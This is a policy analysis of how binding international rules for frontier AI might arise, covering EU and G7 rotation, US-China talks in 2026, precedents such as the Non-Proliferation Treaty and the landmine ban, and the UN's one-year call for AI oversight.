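The G7 chair rotates in a fixed order, as the EU Council presidency does, and passes from France in 2026 to the United States in 2027. A new G7 chair can drop its predecessor's project, but an EU bill remains pending until governments and Parliament adopt or reject it or the Commission withdraws it. Ireland had to take over the Digital Omnibus's data bill from Cyprus, and Lithuania will inherit it from Ireland.

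The EU's Court of Justice makes EU rules credible to companies as well as governments. Google used the court in 2023 to avoid an Austrian law, and the Commission can defend its fines there. The AI treaty has no court of its own. Hoxtell suggests that judges at the European Court of Human Rights might use the treaty to interpret existing rights. However, they hear complaints against states and cannot fine a developer.

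### Two powers or many

A common view is that only the United States and China can start binding rules for frontier AI. The best models come from American companies and the best openly available ones from Chinese companies, so a treaty without them would omit nearly every developer it was meant to control. A developer's location matters most before its model is on sale, because the EU mostly regulates models that companies put on its market, while a legislature with authority over a laboratory can also regulate what happens inside it. The American state laws cover the catastrophic risks of a developer's internal use of its models, and most of the leading American laboratories are in California.

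*U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, 2026) reports that after a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said both sides wanted some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and that the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control". Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement included this agreement.

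The two countries that could do the most have produced less written text than France. They may still be working toward an agreement, and an incident channel could matter a great deal in a crisis. But an oral understanding that each side describes differently is not binding, and neither government has asked its legislature to approve one.

Earlier treaties suggest that smaller countries can start work on international rules that major powers then write. Ireland campaigned from 1958 for a treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted Ireland's resolution in 1961. The Soviet Union and the United States then wrote most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Canada went further in the 1990s by inviting willing countries to negotiate a landmine ban outside the UN. The negotiations produced a binding treaty in 1997, but the United States, Russia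 and China never joined it.

A Canadian-style treaty on frontier AI would have one advantage over the landmine ban, because AI companies want customers in as many rich countries as possible, whereas mine producers could ignore countries that stopped buying. If enough rich countries made the same safety rules a condition of market access, developers would have a reason to comply wherever they were based. The EU has done this for 27 countries. Japan, Canada, the United Kingdom and South Korea could in principle pass matching laws, though so far Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom have preferred voluntary texts for frontier developers. Three of these four also supported the American position on companies in the AI treaty.

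### The UN's one-year call

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The treaty on AI and human rights took about five years from the Helsinki conference to its final text, among countries that mostly shared a legal tradition, while the AI Act took three years.

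The Secretary-General can propose a framework but has no vote on it. The General Assembly can adopt one by majority, but its resolutions on such matters are recommendations. A UN treaty would bind only the countries that ratified it. The Security Council, which held a meeting on AI on 23 September, can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto its decisions.

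A government that wants to use the call could offer a draft, as Ireland did with its resolution on nuclear weapons. The UN already has a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue among governments. The dialogue's 2027 session is due in New York before the year set by Guterres runs out. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will decide how hard to press governments for an answer.
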